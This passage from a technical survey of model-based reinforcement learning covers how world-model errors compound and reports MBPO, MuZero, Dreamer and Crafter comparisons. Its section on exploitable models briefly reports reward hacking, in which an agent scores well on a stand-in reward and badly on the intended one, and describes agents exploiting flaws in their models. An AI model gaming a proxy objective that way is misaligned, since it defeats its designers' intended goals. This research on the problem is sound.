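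An agent that plans in the model can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the policy that is really best and overvalue the one the agent chooses, each by up to the bound.

Actual errors are often far smaller than the lemma's bound. In the pit example, every mistake is permanent and replaces the best state with the worst. More often, the wrongly predicted state is worth about as much as the right one, or the robot can soon recover from it. Some overestimates also cancel underestimates. The lemma also uses the largest error over all states and actions, including those the policy never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model.

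### Errors measured as distances

Total variation does not measure how far off a prediction is. If a robot moves exactly 10 cm and the model predicts 10.1 cm, the two distributions have no overlap, so ε is 1 and the simulation lemma guarantees nothing. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, it is 0.1 cm.

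How fast such errors grow depends on the Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Suppose each prediction from a correct state is off by at most Δ. At every later step, the gap that already exists grows by a factor of at most K, and the model adds a new error of at most Δ. After n steps with a fixed sequence of actions,

error ≤ Δ ( 1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹ )

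For Δ = 1 mm and 50 steps, the bound is about 10 mm if K = 0.9, 50 mm if K = 1, and 1.16 m if K = 1.1. Old errors fade about as fast as new ones arrive if the system pulls nearby states together, but even a tiny error eventually ruins the forecast if the system drives them apart.

Asadi and colleagues derive a matching bound on the value error for a fixed way of acting:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γ K_R Δ / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γK) )

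K_R is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. The underlying sum converges only if γK is below 1. With K = 1, the denominator is (1 − γ)², as in the simulation lemma. When γ = 0.99, the bound is about eleven times smaller with K = 0.9 than with K = 1.

The bound is still a worst case. If two robots in neighbouring cells of a grid try to step the same way and a wall blocks only one of them, the distance between them can grow from 1 to 2. K is therefore 2 for the whole grid, and the bound after ten steps is 1,023Δ even if the robot never comes near a wall. The theorem allows K to be the smaller of the environment's constant and the model's. A smooth model therefore limits the growth of error even in an environment with abrupt changes, and Asadi and colleagues found that controlling the constant of neural-network models helped. But a model that is too smooth will predict collisions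 badly, which raises Δ.

### Short rollouts from real states

Errors have less time to grow in short rollouts, but a short rollout from the start of an episode never reaches its later stages. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), gets around this by starting its rollouts from states in the replay buffer. From each state, the current policy acts in the model for k steps, and the model-free algorithm SAC trains on the simulated transitions. The model is an ensemble of networks, and a randomly chosen member makes each prediction. Even one-step rollouts can produce transitions that aren't in the buffer, since the current policy may choose actions that the agent never tried in those states.

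Their analysis balances the model's errors against the age of the data. Let ε_π measure how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and let ε_m′ be the model's error on the states that the current policy visits. The return in the real environment is at least the return estimated from branched rollouts minus a penalty, which simplifies to

2Rmax ( γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m′ / (1 − γ) )

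Each extra model step shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Adding a step to a rollout of k steps lowers the total as long as γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m′, so using the model for even one step helps only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m′ = 0.05, the total is lowest at 69 steps.

The agent can measure the model's error on its old data but not on the states that a new policy will visit. Without assumptions about how well the model generalizes, Janner and colleagues could only bound ε_m′ by the old error plus 2ε_π. That sum always exceeds ε_π, so the best rollout length under the bound is zero, which means not using the model at all. They then trained models on one policy's data and tested them on the policies that followed. Error rose as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had more training data.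 If the measured rate is low enough, using it in place of the worst case makes the best rollout length at least one step. The argument for MBPO therefore depends on how models were observed to generalize, which may not hold in every environment.

In simulated robot tasks, MBPO learned much faster than SAC and ended at a similar level. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it needed 300,000 real steps to match SAC's performance after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, SAC improved only slightly when it made as many updates per real step as MBPO, so extra training on old data does not explain the gain. The best schedule on Hopper lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

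These gains did not carry over to a similar set of tasks. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) reproduced them on six OpenAI Gym tasks, using one-step rollouts, then ran MBPO with the same settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine. In six of those 15 tasks, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while SAC made progress. The model's one-step error in the six failed tasks stayed above 25% of the size of the quantity it was predicting, and above 100% in the hopper tasks, even on its own training data. In the Gym tasks, it fell well below 25%. Keeping rollouts short does not solve this problem, because the error is already large after one step.

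Model error explains only part of MBPO's poor performance. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the learned model with the simulator, MBPO could learn in tasks where it had failed, but in four of the six tasks tested it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. MBPO makes 20 updates for each real step, and networks trained so intensively can lose their ability to learn. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks made MBPO work in some tasks where it had failed, but SAC with the same resets did better in most tasks.

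### How fast errors grow in practice

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured how prediction error grew in a linear system with three state variables as they varied its eigenvalue. Disturbances die out when the eigenvalue is below 1 and grow when it is above 1, so it plays roughly the role of K. When the eigenvalue was well below 1, the error soon levelled off. The error grew quickly as the eigenvalue approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot.

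Other properties of the system mattered less. Random noise raised the overall level of error but did not make it grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to as many as 81 did not make error grow faster either, provided the dynamics stayed equally stable. In simulated robot tasks, no type of model was consistently the most accurate. Error often levelled off in these tasks too, but usually only after the predictions had become useless for control. Always predicting zero gave competitive long-range error, though no planner could use such predictions. A flat error curve can therefore mean that a forecast no longer contains useful information.

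Later measurements also show large differences between architectures. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained four kinds of model on randomly collected data and had each predict 90 steps after seeing ten real ones. On a task with a rotating object, MoSim, which learns equations of motion, had a mean squared error of about 0.0000001, while the recurrent model from DreamerV3 had 0.084. On the Atari game Pong, MoSim was the worst of the four, and its error was about eight times that of the best model, a diffusion model. MoSim's errors also grew exponentially with the length of the rollout, while those of the other three changed much less. Li and colleagues suggest that MoSim has little ability to correct its errors because it predicts each state only from the one before. In a task with a spinning object, error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

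The problem persists in models that work from images. In *InJePA* (2026), a robot navigates by planning in a latent space, and the model's prediction error rises by 19% between steps four and eight of a rollout. The robot succeeds in 64% of trials with four-step plans and 58% with eight-step plans, although the growing error is only one possible reason for the drop. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that accuracy clearly falls after one or two steps, so its method uses one-step rollouts.

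Better models can slow the growth of error. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) compares video models over 64 predicted frames. At first, its method, ReCAP, was only slightly better than a model that used its full context, but the gap widened with time. By the last frame, on a standard measure of visual error, the full-context model scored 0.159 and ReCAP 0.106 on one dataset, and 0.233 and 0.204 on another. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews this and other approaches to compounding error, such as ensembles and shorter rollouts, and concludes that none eliminates it.

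### Why the best plan tends to be overestimated

Most of these measurements use action sequences recorded in advance. A planning agent instead chooses actions because the model predicts a good outcome, which favours actions whose outcomes the model overestimates.

Suppose an agent can choose a familiar plan worth 11, which the model evaluates correctly, or one of several unfamiliar plans worth 10 each. The model's estimate for each unfamiliar plan is equally likely to be 12 or 8, independently of the others, so its estimate for every plan is correct on average. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, so it picks an unfamiliar one whenever at least one estimate is 12.

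| Number of unfamiliar plans | Chance that the agent picks one | Average predicted return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 11.50 | 10.50 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 11.88 | 10.13 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 12.00 | 10.00 |

The model is equally accurate in every row. As the agent considers more plans, the predicted return rises and the true return falls.

The example exaggerates the effect in some ways. Real plans usually differ more in value, so a good one can stand out despite the errors. Similar plans also tend to have similar errors, which gives the search fewer independent chances to find an overestimate. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't affect the choice, because it leaves their order unchanged. An agent that keeps learning will also try the overestimated plan, get a worse result than the model predicted, and be able to correct the model. But it won't correct the model's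 underestimate of a good plan in this way, because it has no reason to try that plan.

### Exploitable models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a definition of model exploitation based on how policies rank. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

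J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

An agent that trusts the model would then choose π′ over π, although π is better. A model that overestimates every policy by the same amount is not exploitable under this definition, but a very accurate model can be.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes at least one randomized policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless the model and the environment rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, the set of nearly deterministic policies, and the set of policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best. Restricting the agent to good policies therefore does not avoid the problem.

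The proof relies on how small changes to a policy affect its return. Suppose that making a step to the right slightly more likely in cell 2 of a corridor adds 0.020 to the return, both in the environment and in the model. The same change in cell 3 adds 0.010 in the environment and 0.012 in the model. If a step to the right becomes more likely by that amount in cell 2 and less likely by 1.8 times that amount in cell 3, the return changes by 0.020 − 0.018 = +0.002 in the environment and by 0.020 − 0.0216 = −0.0016 in the model. The new policy is therefore better in the environment but worse in the model.

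Such a trade exists whenever the gradients of J and Ĵ, the directions in which each rises fastest, differ at some policy in the open set. Otherwise, they point the same way throughout the set. With finitely many states and actions, both returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so their values in a small region determine their values everywhere. The gradients must then point the same way for all policies, which makes Ĵ an increasing function of J, so the model ranks every policy correctly.

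The definition copies one that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent does well on a stand-in reward and badly on the intended one. They proved the corresponding theorem for reward functions, but their proof does not carry over to transition probabilities because a policy's return is linear in the rewards and nonlinear in those probabilities. The probabilities also can't be negative and must sum to 1, whereas rewards can take any value. The new proof covers both cases.

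For finite sets of policies, the results for reward functions and models differ. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for any reward function, there is another that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, for example by making two of them equally good. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that rules out some degenerate sets. No such alternative is guaranteed for models. The counterexample has two states, each with one action that has a reward of 1 and one that has a reward of 0. The three policies choose the rewarded action in both states, in one state, or in neither. They rank in that order whatever the dynamics are, so every model ranks them the same way.

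No model in this counterexample is exploitable, so it does not show that finite policy sets are dangerous. The simulation lemma bounds a model's value errors, and if these are all smaller than half the smallest nonzero difference between the returns of two policies in the set, the model cannot reverse the ranking of any pair. An agent that picks from a short list of policies with clearly different returns may therefore be safe with an imperfect model, but an agent that fine-tunes action probabilities does not have this protection.

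### A safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, like the one in the corridor. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also defines a relaxed version with a tolerance τ, in which a reversal counts only if the two policies differ by more than τ in the environment and by more than τ, in the opposite direction, in the model. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr's bound then yields a safe horizon

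H = ( 1 + τ + √( (1 − τ)² + 4τ/ε ) ) / 2

The safe horizon H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), at which Lobel and Parr's bound on the model's error reaches τ. A reversal larger than τ requires the model's errors on the two policies to add up to more than 2τ, so at least one of them must exceed τ. Such a reversal is therefore impossible as long as the effective horizon is at most H.

For ε = 0.01 and τ = 1, H is 11 steps, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.91. Planning over 100 steps with the same tolerance would require a model with an ε of about 0.0001. A rougher rule, H ≈ √(τ/ε), gives almost the same horizons, 10 and 100 steps. Under this rule, doubling the horizon requires cutting ε to about a quarter.

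The formula is exact for the worst case. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls into a pit. One action is safe and the other carries a 1% risk of falling, but the model swaps their risks. With γ = 0.99, an agent that plans with this model gets a return of about 50, while the safe action would give it 100.

Reversals can be much smaller than the formula allows. The paper gives two exploitable models of a three-state environment with γ = 0.9 and a largest possible return of 10. The first has an ε of 0.81 and a limit of 8.79, but the largest reversal found was 0.66. The second has an ε of 0.64 and a limit of 8.52, and the largest reversal found was 4.35. The less accurate model was therefore much less exploitable. These results don't show what is typical of trained models, because both models came from a search for exploitable examples among random ones, and the comparison covers only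 policies that use the same action probabilities in every state.

An agent can't easily calculate its own safe horizon, because the formula requires the largest error over all states and actions, including those missing from the training data. The formula also measures error by total variation, which can treat a tiny error as the largest possible one. If the model places a robot 1 mm from its true position, and the state description is fine enough to register the difference, ε is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + τ steps.

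The theorem proves that badly ranked pairs of policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will lead an agent to one, or how much return the agent would lose. Janner and colleagues found little sign of exploitation in MBPO. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. Other researchers have recorded clear cases of exploitation and developed remedies for it. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes exploitation as concentrated where the model has little data and is therefore most uncertain. If so, the damage would depend on how often the search leads the agent into those regions and how wrong the model is there.

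## Matched agents trained with and without a model

A world model can help an agent in new situations or mislead it, and researchers can't tell from theory which effect is larger for a given network and environment. They can measure the net effect by training two agents with the same code, network architecture and replay, and giving only one of them a model. Without this matching, a higher score might come from a better network.

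The two agents are never completely matched, because planning takes extra computation and the model-free agent needs a learning rule that doesn't use the model. Researchers also tend to make the model-free agent by removing parts from a successful model-based one, so the shared settings may suit the model-based agent better.

### From Q-learning to MuZero

In 2021, Anand and colleagues built a Q-learning agent by removing the model-based parts of MuZero. The agent took the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random actions, rather than using MuZero's tree search. To keep its network similar to MuZero's, they computed that value as a predicted reward plus the value of the latent state one step later. The agent therefore still had a rudimentary model, but they trained it to predict only one step ahead.

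Each agent trained for 30 million frames on 500 levels of a Procgen game, then played levels it had not seen. Anand and colleagues also tested an intermediate agent, which learned a five-step value-equivalent model like MuZero's but acted by Q-learning. They also added self-supervised losses, which train the network to predict more than rewards, values and policies. The reconstruction loss trains the model to predict the image. The contrastive loss trains it to distinguish the encoding of the true future frame from encodings of unrelated frames. The self-predictive loss trains it to predict the agent's future latent state.

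The table gives average scores over the 16 games, on a scale where 0 and 1 are a game's reference minimum and maximum.

| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a five-step model | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Q-learning with a five-step model and reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 |
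| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Learning the five-step model raised the score on unseen levels by 0.09, although the agent never planned with it, so the gain must come from better internal representations. MuZero scored another 0.05 higher. That increase reflects at least two changes, because MuZero searches when it acts and also trains its policy on the search results. Still, about two-thirds of the difference between Q-learning and MuZero came from learning a model, and the rest from planning with it.

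Q-learning with a model and image reconstruction scored slightly higher than plain MuZero, though the ranges across training runs overlapped. When both kinds of agent reconstructed images, MuZero led by only 0.03.

The training scores suggest that planning mostly made the agent better at the game overall. Planning added 0.12 on the training levels but only 0.05 on unseen ones, so the generalization gap grew from 0.15 to 0.22. The contrastive and self-predictive losses instead added more on unseen levels than on training levels. Anand and colleagues also compared agents at equal training scores and found that those with self-supervised losses generally did better on unseen levels.

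MuZero's average of 0.50 was slightly above the 0.485 of the best specialized model-free method at the time, which had trained on 200 million frames. But the average hides large differences between games:

- In Fruitbot, Q-learning scored 0.69 on unseen levels and MuZero 0.31. Reconstruction raised MuZero to 0.57, still below plain Q-learning. Anand and colleagues attribute such failures to a poor model, whose errors compound during planning.
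- In Chaser, Q-learning scored 0.17, Q-learning with a model 0.68 and MuZero 0.24. Reconstruction visibly improved MuZero's predictions of where the character would be, but its score stayed at 0.24. With either of the other two losses, it rose to 0.89.
- In Maze, every agent scored below zero on unseen levels, although MuZero had reached 0.58 on the training levels.

Maze is the game most like the corridor and grid examples where knowing the rules of movement should be enough. None of these agents, with or without a model, learned to find their way through new mazes from 500 examples.

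### The number of training levels

Anand and colleagues then varied the number of levels MuZero trained on. The last column shows the best of the three self-supervised variants in each row.

| Training levels | MuZero, training levels | MuZero, unseen levels | Best self-supervised variant, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
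| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

MuZero's training score hardly changed, but its score on unseen levels rose almost tenfold. So a learned model and tree search were almost useless in new levels when the agent had trained on only ten. Presumably, an agent can do well on ten levels by learning facts that hold only there, and its model can fit those levels without capturing the rules that all levels share.

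Self-supervised losses also helped little with 10 levels and much more with 100 or more. The exact figures are uncertain, since the results for 10 and 100 levels come from one training run per agent. This part of the study had no Q-learning agent, so it doesn't show whether planning becomes more or less valuable as the number of levels grows.

### What search contributes

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates the ways MuZero uses search. It tests variants of the agent on eight tasks, including Atari games, the puzzle game Sokoban, Go on a small board and simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

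A variant that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets, and did not search when acting, had a median score of 46.7%. Deeper search raised the score to 68.5% when used only to compute training targets, and to 66.7% when used only to choose actions during training. With both, the agent reached 90.3%. Search at test time added the remaining 9.7 points. In another experiment that varied the amount of search in fully trained agents, the difference between full MuZero and the agent without search at test time was 7.4 points.

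By the end of training, the policy and value function had therefore captured most of the benefit of search. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot (a swinging two-link arm), where test-time search mattered a great deal. Elsewhere, more search could even lower scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score across tasks was 4.7 points below the normal agent's.

These results come mostly from agents tested in the environment they trained in, where search adds little to a well-trained policy. Planning should help more in an unfamiliar environment, as Young and colleagues also expected. Hamrick and colleagues tested this in Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman with generated mazes. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then tested them on new ones.

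In new mazes, search with the learned model raised scores only very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and more search lowered them sharply. Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the game's own simulator. Search now raised scores more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the test mazes. They fell once the search reached 3,125 simulations.

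A perfect simulator makes no errors about what happens next, so the remaining errors must come from the policy and value function that guide the search. A test with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy, supported this. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations try each one once, and the agent then takes the action whose result has the highest estimated value. Even with the perfect simulator, agents that did this played much worse than agents that just followed their policy. The value estimates seem to be less reliable for actions the policy rarely takes, and a search over all actions tends to select the overestimated ones.

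Hamrick and colleagues see a dilemma in this. If the policy and value function don't generalize, search with a good model won't make up for it, but if they do, it is unclear why the agent needs a model at all. Search can still help in intermediate cases, since searching with the simulator helped agents whose policies were trained on few mazes. But the agent needs both an accurate model and value estimates that are at least roughly right.

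Later work gives more weight to planning at test time. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, compares agents on tasks outside their training distribution whose dynamics share a common structure. Agents that used model predictive control did better on these tasks than Dyna agents, which use the model only to generate training experience. The model-free agents had more difficulty with them, which the thesis attributes to memorization. The agents in the thesis represent the scene as a set of objects, which may let both the model and the value function generalize more easily than MuZero's.

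### New tasks for a robot arm

Anand and colleagues ran the same comparison on the Meta-World robot arm. In the easiest version, ML-1, the task stays the same and only the target position changes. MuZero succeeded in 100% of test episodes and Q-learning in at least 97.5%, so a model could improve the results very little.

ML-10 and ML-45 are harder. The agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks, such as opening a drawer, and then faces tasks with reward functions it has never trained on.

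| Benchmark | Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, zero-shot | New tasks, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10 | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| ML-10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| ML-45 | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| ML-45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |

MuZero did better zero-shot than the model-free agent on both ML-10 and ML-45, but it still failed at most attempts. ML-10 has only five test tasks, so reliably solving one more would raise the score by 20 percentage points, about the size of MuZero's lead. The agents could learn something about the new task during an episode, because they received their past rewards as an input. After 10 million frames of fine-tuning, MuZero's advantage remained on ML-10 but not on ML-45.

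Self-supervised losses helped a great deal in Procgen but did not help here. On ML-10, the contrastive and self-predictive losses lowered MuZero's zero-shot success to 17.0% and 17.8%. Reconstruction made little difference on either benchmark.

Anand and colleagues suggest four reasons for the weak transfer. The training data came from agents pursuing the training tasks, so the model may be inaccurate in situations that matter only for other tasks. A value-equivalent model may also over-represent features that predict the training rewards. During fine-tuning, an agent with an accurate model of the dynamics still has to discover what earns reward. Finally, MuZero's input includes only the last 15 frames, which may be too few to identify the task.

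The first two reasons concern what the model learned, while the other two would hold even with a perfect model of the dynamics. The experiment doesn't separate the four. Reconstruction should have counteracted the model's bias towards reward-relevant features, though it could not make up for missing data. It didn't help, which weakly favours the explanations other than that bias.

### Exploration before the task is known

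If task-driven data is the problem, an agent could explore before it has a task. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, with agents based on the same matched pair. The model-based agent was MuZero with the self-predictive loss, and the model-free agent was Q-learning with the same architecture.

In the first phase, agents received no task reward, only an intrinsic reward for novelty computed by random network distillation. In this method, a fixed network with random weights converts each observation into a set of numbers, and the agent learns to predict those numbers. It predicts poorly on observations unlike any it has seen, so the prediction error serves as a reward for visiting unfamiliar states. In the second phase, the agents fine-tuned on the task reward alone.

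Walker and colleagues independently varied whether agents were model-based or model-free in each of the two phases, exploration and fine-tuning. They used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with a new world in every episode and 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. Agents explored for 150 million steps and were then fine-tuned for 1 million.

| Exploration | Fine-tuning | Score | Final reward |
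|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The reward mostly counts achievements in an episode. The score is a geometric mean of the success rates over all fine-tuning episodes, so it favours agents that sometimes unlock difficult achievements or learn early. According to the paper's text, the fully model-free agent is the worst. But among the four agents that explored first, the one with model-free exploration and model-based fine-tuning has the lowest score, and the one with model-based exploration and model-free fine-tuning has the lowest reward.

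Each agent that used a model in only one phase did better than the fully model-free agent on one measure and worse on the other. Using a model in both phases more than doubled the score. Only the agent that did so could keep its dynamics network, because a model-free agent does not pass on a trained one after exploration or use one in fine-tuning.

The model-based agent also explored better, reaching more achievements before it had received any task reward. To separate this advantage from the benefit of the dynamics network itself, Walker and colleagues reset parts of the fully model-based agent before fine-tuning. Performance fell a little when they reset the networks that predict rewards, values and policies from the model's future states, and further when they also reset the dynamics network. Resetting the policy prior caused another drop, so the agent benefited from both its learned dynamics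 and its exploratory policy. Keeping the exploration phase's reward and value predictions for the current state, which reflected the state's novelty, made no apparent difference.

Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, reached a similar conclusion with different agents. Their agents explored for up to 2 million frames and then had 100,000 frames to learn each of 12 simulated robot tasks. Without the exploration phase, the model-free agent DrQ-v2 reached 17.7% of a supervised reference score and DreamerV2 reached 28.2%. With it, the best earlier model-free method reached 39.0%, and a Dreamer agent using the exploration method Plan2Explore reached 76.6%. The architectures were not matched, but the gain from exploration was more than twice as large for the agent with a world model. The researchers explain that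 everything a model-free agent learns while exploring depends on the exploration reward, whereas a model of the dynamics stays useful when the reward changes.

Always keeping the model, always discarding the value function, and keeping the policy only for tasks with frequent rewards raised Dreamer's result to 83.1%. In tasks with rare rewards, an exploring policy could move the robot away from the goal. The policy did help in Crafter, even though rewards there are also infrequent. One likely reason is that an agent exploring Crafter collects many achievements along the way. Letting the Dreamer agent also plan when choosing actions raised the result to 88.9%. This gain of about 6 points is close to the effect of test-time search in MuZero.

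Walker and colleagues found smaller benefits on robot arms. In RoboDesk, where the arm faces the same desk and objects in both phases, the fully model-based agent learned faster than an agent trained from scratch but finished at about the same level. The advantage was clearest in difficult tasks such as lifting a ball. Agents that explored with a model did consistently better than those that used a model only for fine-tuning.

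The test tasks in Meta-World's ML-10 include objects that were absent during exploration. The fully model-based agent again beat the other pre-trained agents, but its small advantage over training from scratch disappeared after about 20 million of the 85 million fine-tuning frames. Agents that had explored without a model did worse than those trained from scratch. Walker and colleagues suspect that only knowledge of the arm carried over, and that this was not enough. The new objects also have new dynamics, which makes the earlier ML-10 results harder to interpret as a test of new rewards alone.

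*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) extended reward-free exploration to DreamerV3 and tested 24 exploration rewards, but did not include a model-free agent for comparison. After 5 million steps of exploration in Craftax Classic, a fast version of Crafter, the best agent reached 51% of the return of an agent trained on the task. In simulated robot tasks with direct access to joint states, many of the exploration rewards produced agents that matched the one trained on the task. In Craftax, more policy training inside the finished model improved an agent's first attempts but impaired its later learning in the real environment.

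### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A model-free agent has beaten DreamerV3 in Craftax Classic. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) gave their model-free agent a larger network and a memory, and trained it with the standard algorithm PPO. It earned 55.5% of the maximum reward after a million steps. DreamerV3 earned 47.2% when they ran it on Craftax Classic, and its published result on the original Crafter was 53.2%. The previous best model-free agent had scored about 47%, so which approach appeared better depended on how much work had gone into the model-free agent.

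A transformer world model was then added to the agent. Every episode takes place in a new world, so the agent is tested on layouts it has not seen, with an unlimited supply of training levels.

| Agent | Reward, % of maximum |
|---|---|
| Model-free | 55.5 |
| First world model, policy trained only in imagination | 31.9 |
| First world model, policy trained on real and imagined experience | 43.4 |
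| Best world model, policy trained only in imagination | 55.0 |
| Best world model, real and imagined experience from the start | 33.5 |
| Best world model, real experience first, then both | 67.4 |

The agent did much worse with the first world model than with no model. With the best model, it did 12 points better than the model-free agent, but only when the policy also kept learning from real experience and imagination training began after the model had trained on 200,000 real steps. Training on an immature model halved the agent's reward.

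Much of the improvement came from the way the model encodes images. Craftax draws its world on a grid of square tiles, each seven pixels wide. The best model divides the image into patches of the same size and matches each patch against a stored collection. With patches five pixels wide, the agent's reward fell to 57.3%, barely above the model-free agent, and with patches nine pixels wide it fell to 45.5%. The advantage therefore depended on building the game's tile size into the model, and real camera images rarely have such a simple structure.

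The comparison also lacks a model-free agent with experience replay. PPO uses each real trajectory when it arrives and then discards it, while the model-based agent stores real experience to train its model and makes many additional policy updates in imagination. Some of the 12 points might therefore come from extra learning per real step, which a replay buffer could also give a model-free agent. The model-free agent trained in 15 minutes, compared with 759 for the best model-based agent.

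*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) supports the earlier Procgen result that an agent can gain from model learning without planning. Its agent, ULD, acts without a model but learns its representations with methods from model-based agents. It matched or surpassed model-based agents on several standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks test agents in the environments they trained in, so they don't show whether the same holds for new levels.

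*DREAMer-VXS* (2025) found a larger advantage for world models in new layouts than in familiar ones. It compared a Dreamer-type agent for vehicles that explore with two model-free algorithms, SAC and TD3. In the training environment, the Dreamer-type agent's return was 9% higher than SAC's and 15% higher than TD3's. In an unseen maze, these leads grew to 40% and 73%. However, the agents differ in more than the model. For example, a Dreamer agent also has a recurrent memory, which could help in a maze whether or not the agent simulates future states.

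Model-free agents do better in some tests where only appearance changes. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images of simulated robots, then changed the backgrounds, lighting or camera position. The model-free agent SRM, which artificially alters its training images, averaged a return of 752 on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and 92 on Robosuite, a set of robot-arm tasks. The model-based agent DreamerV3 averaged 635 and 64, and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned latent model, averaged 599 and 40.

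SRM's altered training images explain at least part of its lead. DrQ-v2, a model-free agent with much milder image alterations, scored 626 and 41, below DreamerV3 on both sets of tasks. Park and colleagues argue that world models are also inherently more vulnerable, because an unfamiliar image produces an unfamiliar latent state and the error grows along the rollout. This explanation fits TD-MPC2 better than DreamerV3, which doesn't roll its model forward when it acts. Training TD-MPC2 on heavily altered images alone did not solve the problem. Their method, VIGOR, also trains the model to predict the same future from an altered image as from a nearly clean one. It raised TD-MPC2's returns to 778 and 132, above SRM's.

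## Comparisons from fixed datasets without rewards

In most of the matched comparisons, each agent collected its own experience, so a higher score could mean that the agent learned more from its data or that it gathered better data. Walker and colleagues found signs of both in Crafter. Training every method on the same fixed dataset rules out better data as an explanation. It also makes the test harder for planners, because an agent that can't act during training can't try the plans its model overrates and find out that they fail.

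A dataset without rewards contains only observations and actions, so no method can specialize in one task. Model-free methods can still learn to reach goals from it by hindsight relabelling. They pick two states from the same recorded trajectory and treat the later one as the goal. The recording shows one way to get there, whatever the agent was doing at the time. A world model can train on the transitions as they are and needs a goal only at test time.

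### Five model-free methods and a planner

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, used 23 datasets from two simulated navigation environments to compare a planner with five model-free methods:

- Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) imitates the recorded actions that led to a goal.
- Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning (GCIQL) learns a value function for reaching each goal and trains a policy on it.
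- HIQL trains two policies on one value function. One policy picks subgoals and the other reaches them.
- Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) learns which goals tend to follow which states, and trains a policy on that.
- HILP learns a latent space in which the distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them. Its policy learns to move in any given direction in that space. Like forward-backward representations, it aims at tasks beyond reaching goals.

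The planner, PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model), is a joint-embedding model like LeWorldModel. An encoder h turns the first observation s₀ into a latent state, and a predictor f rolls it forward along the recorded actions:

ẑ₀ = h(s₀), ẑₜ = f(ẑₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

prediction loss = Σₜ ‖ẑₜ − h(sₜ)‖²

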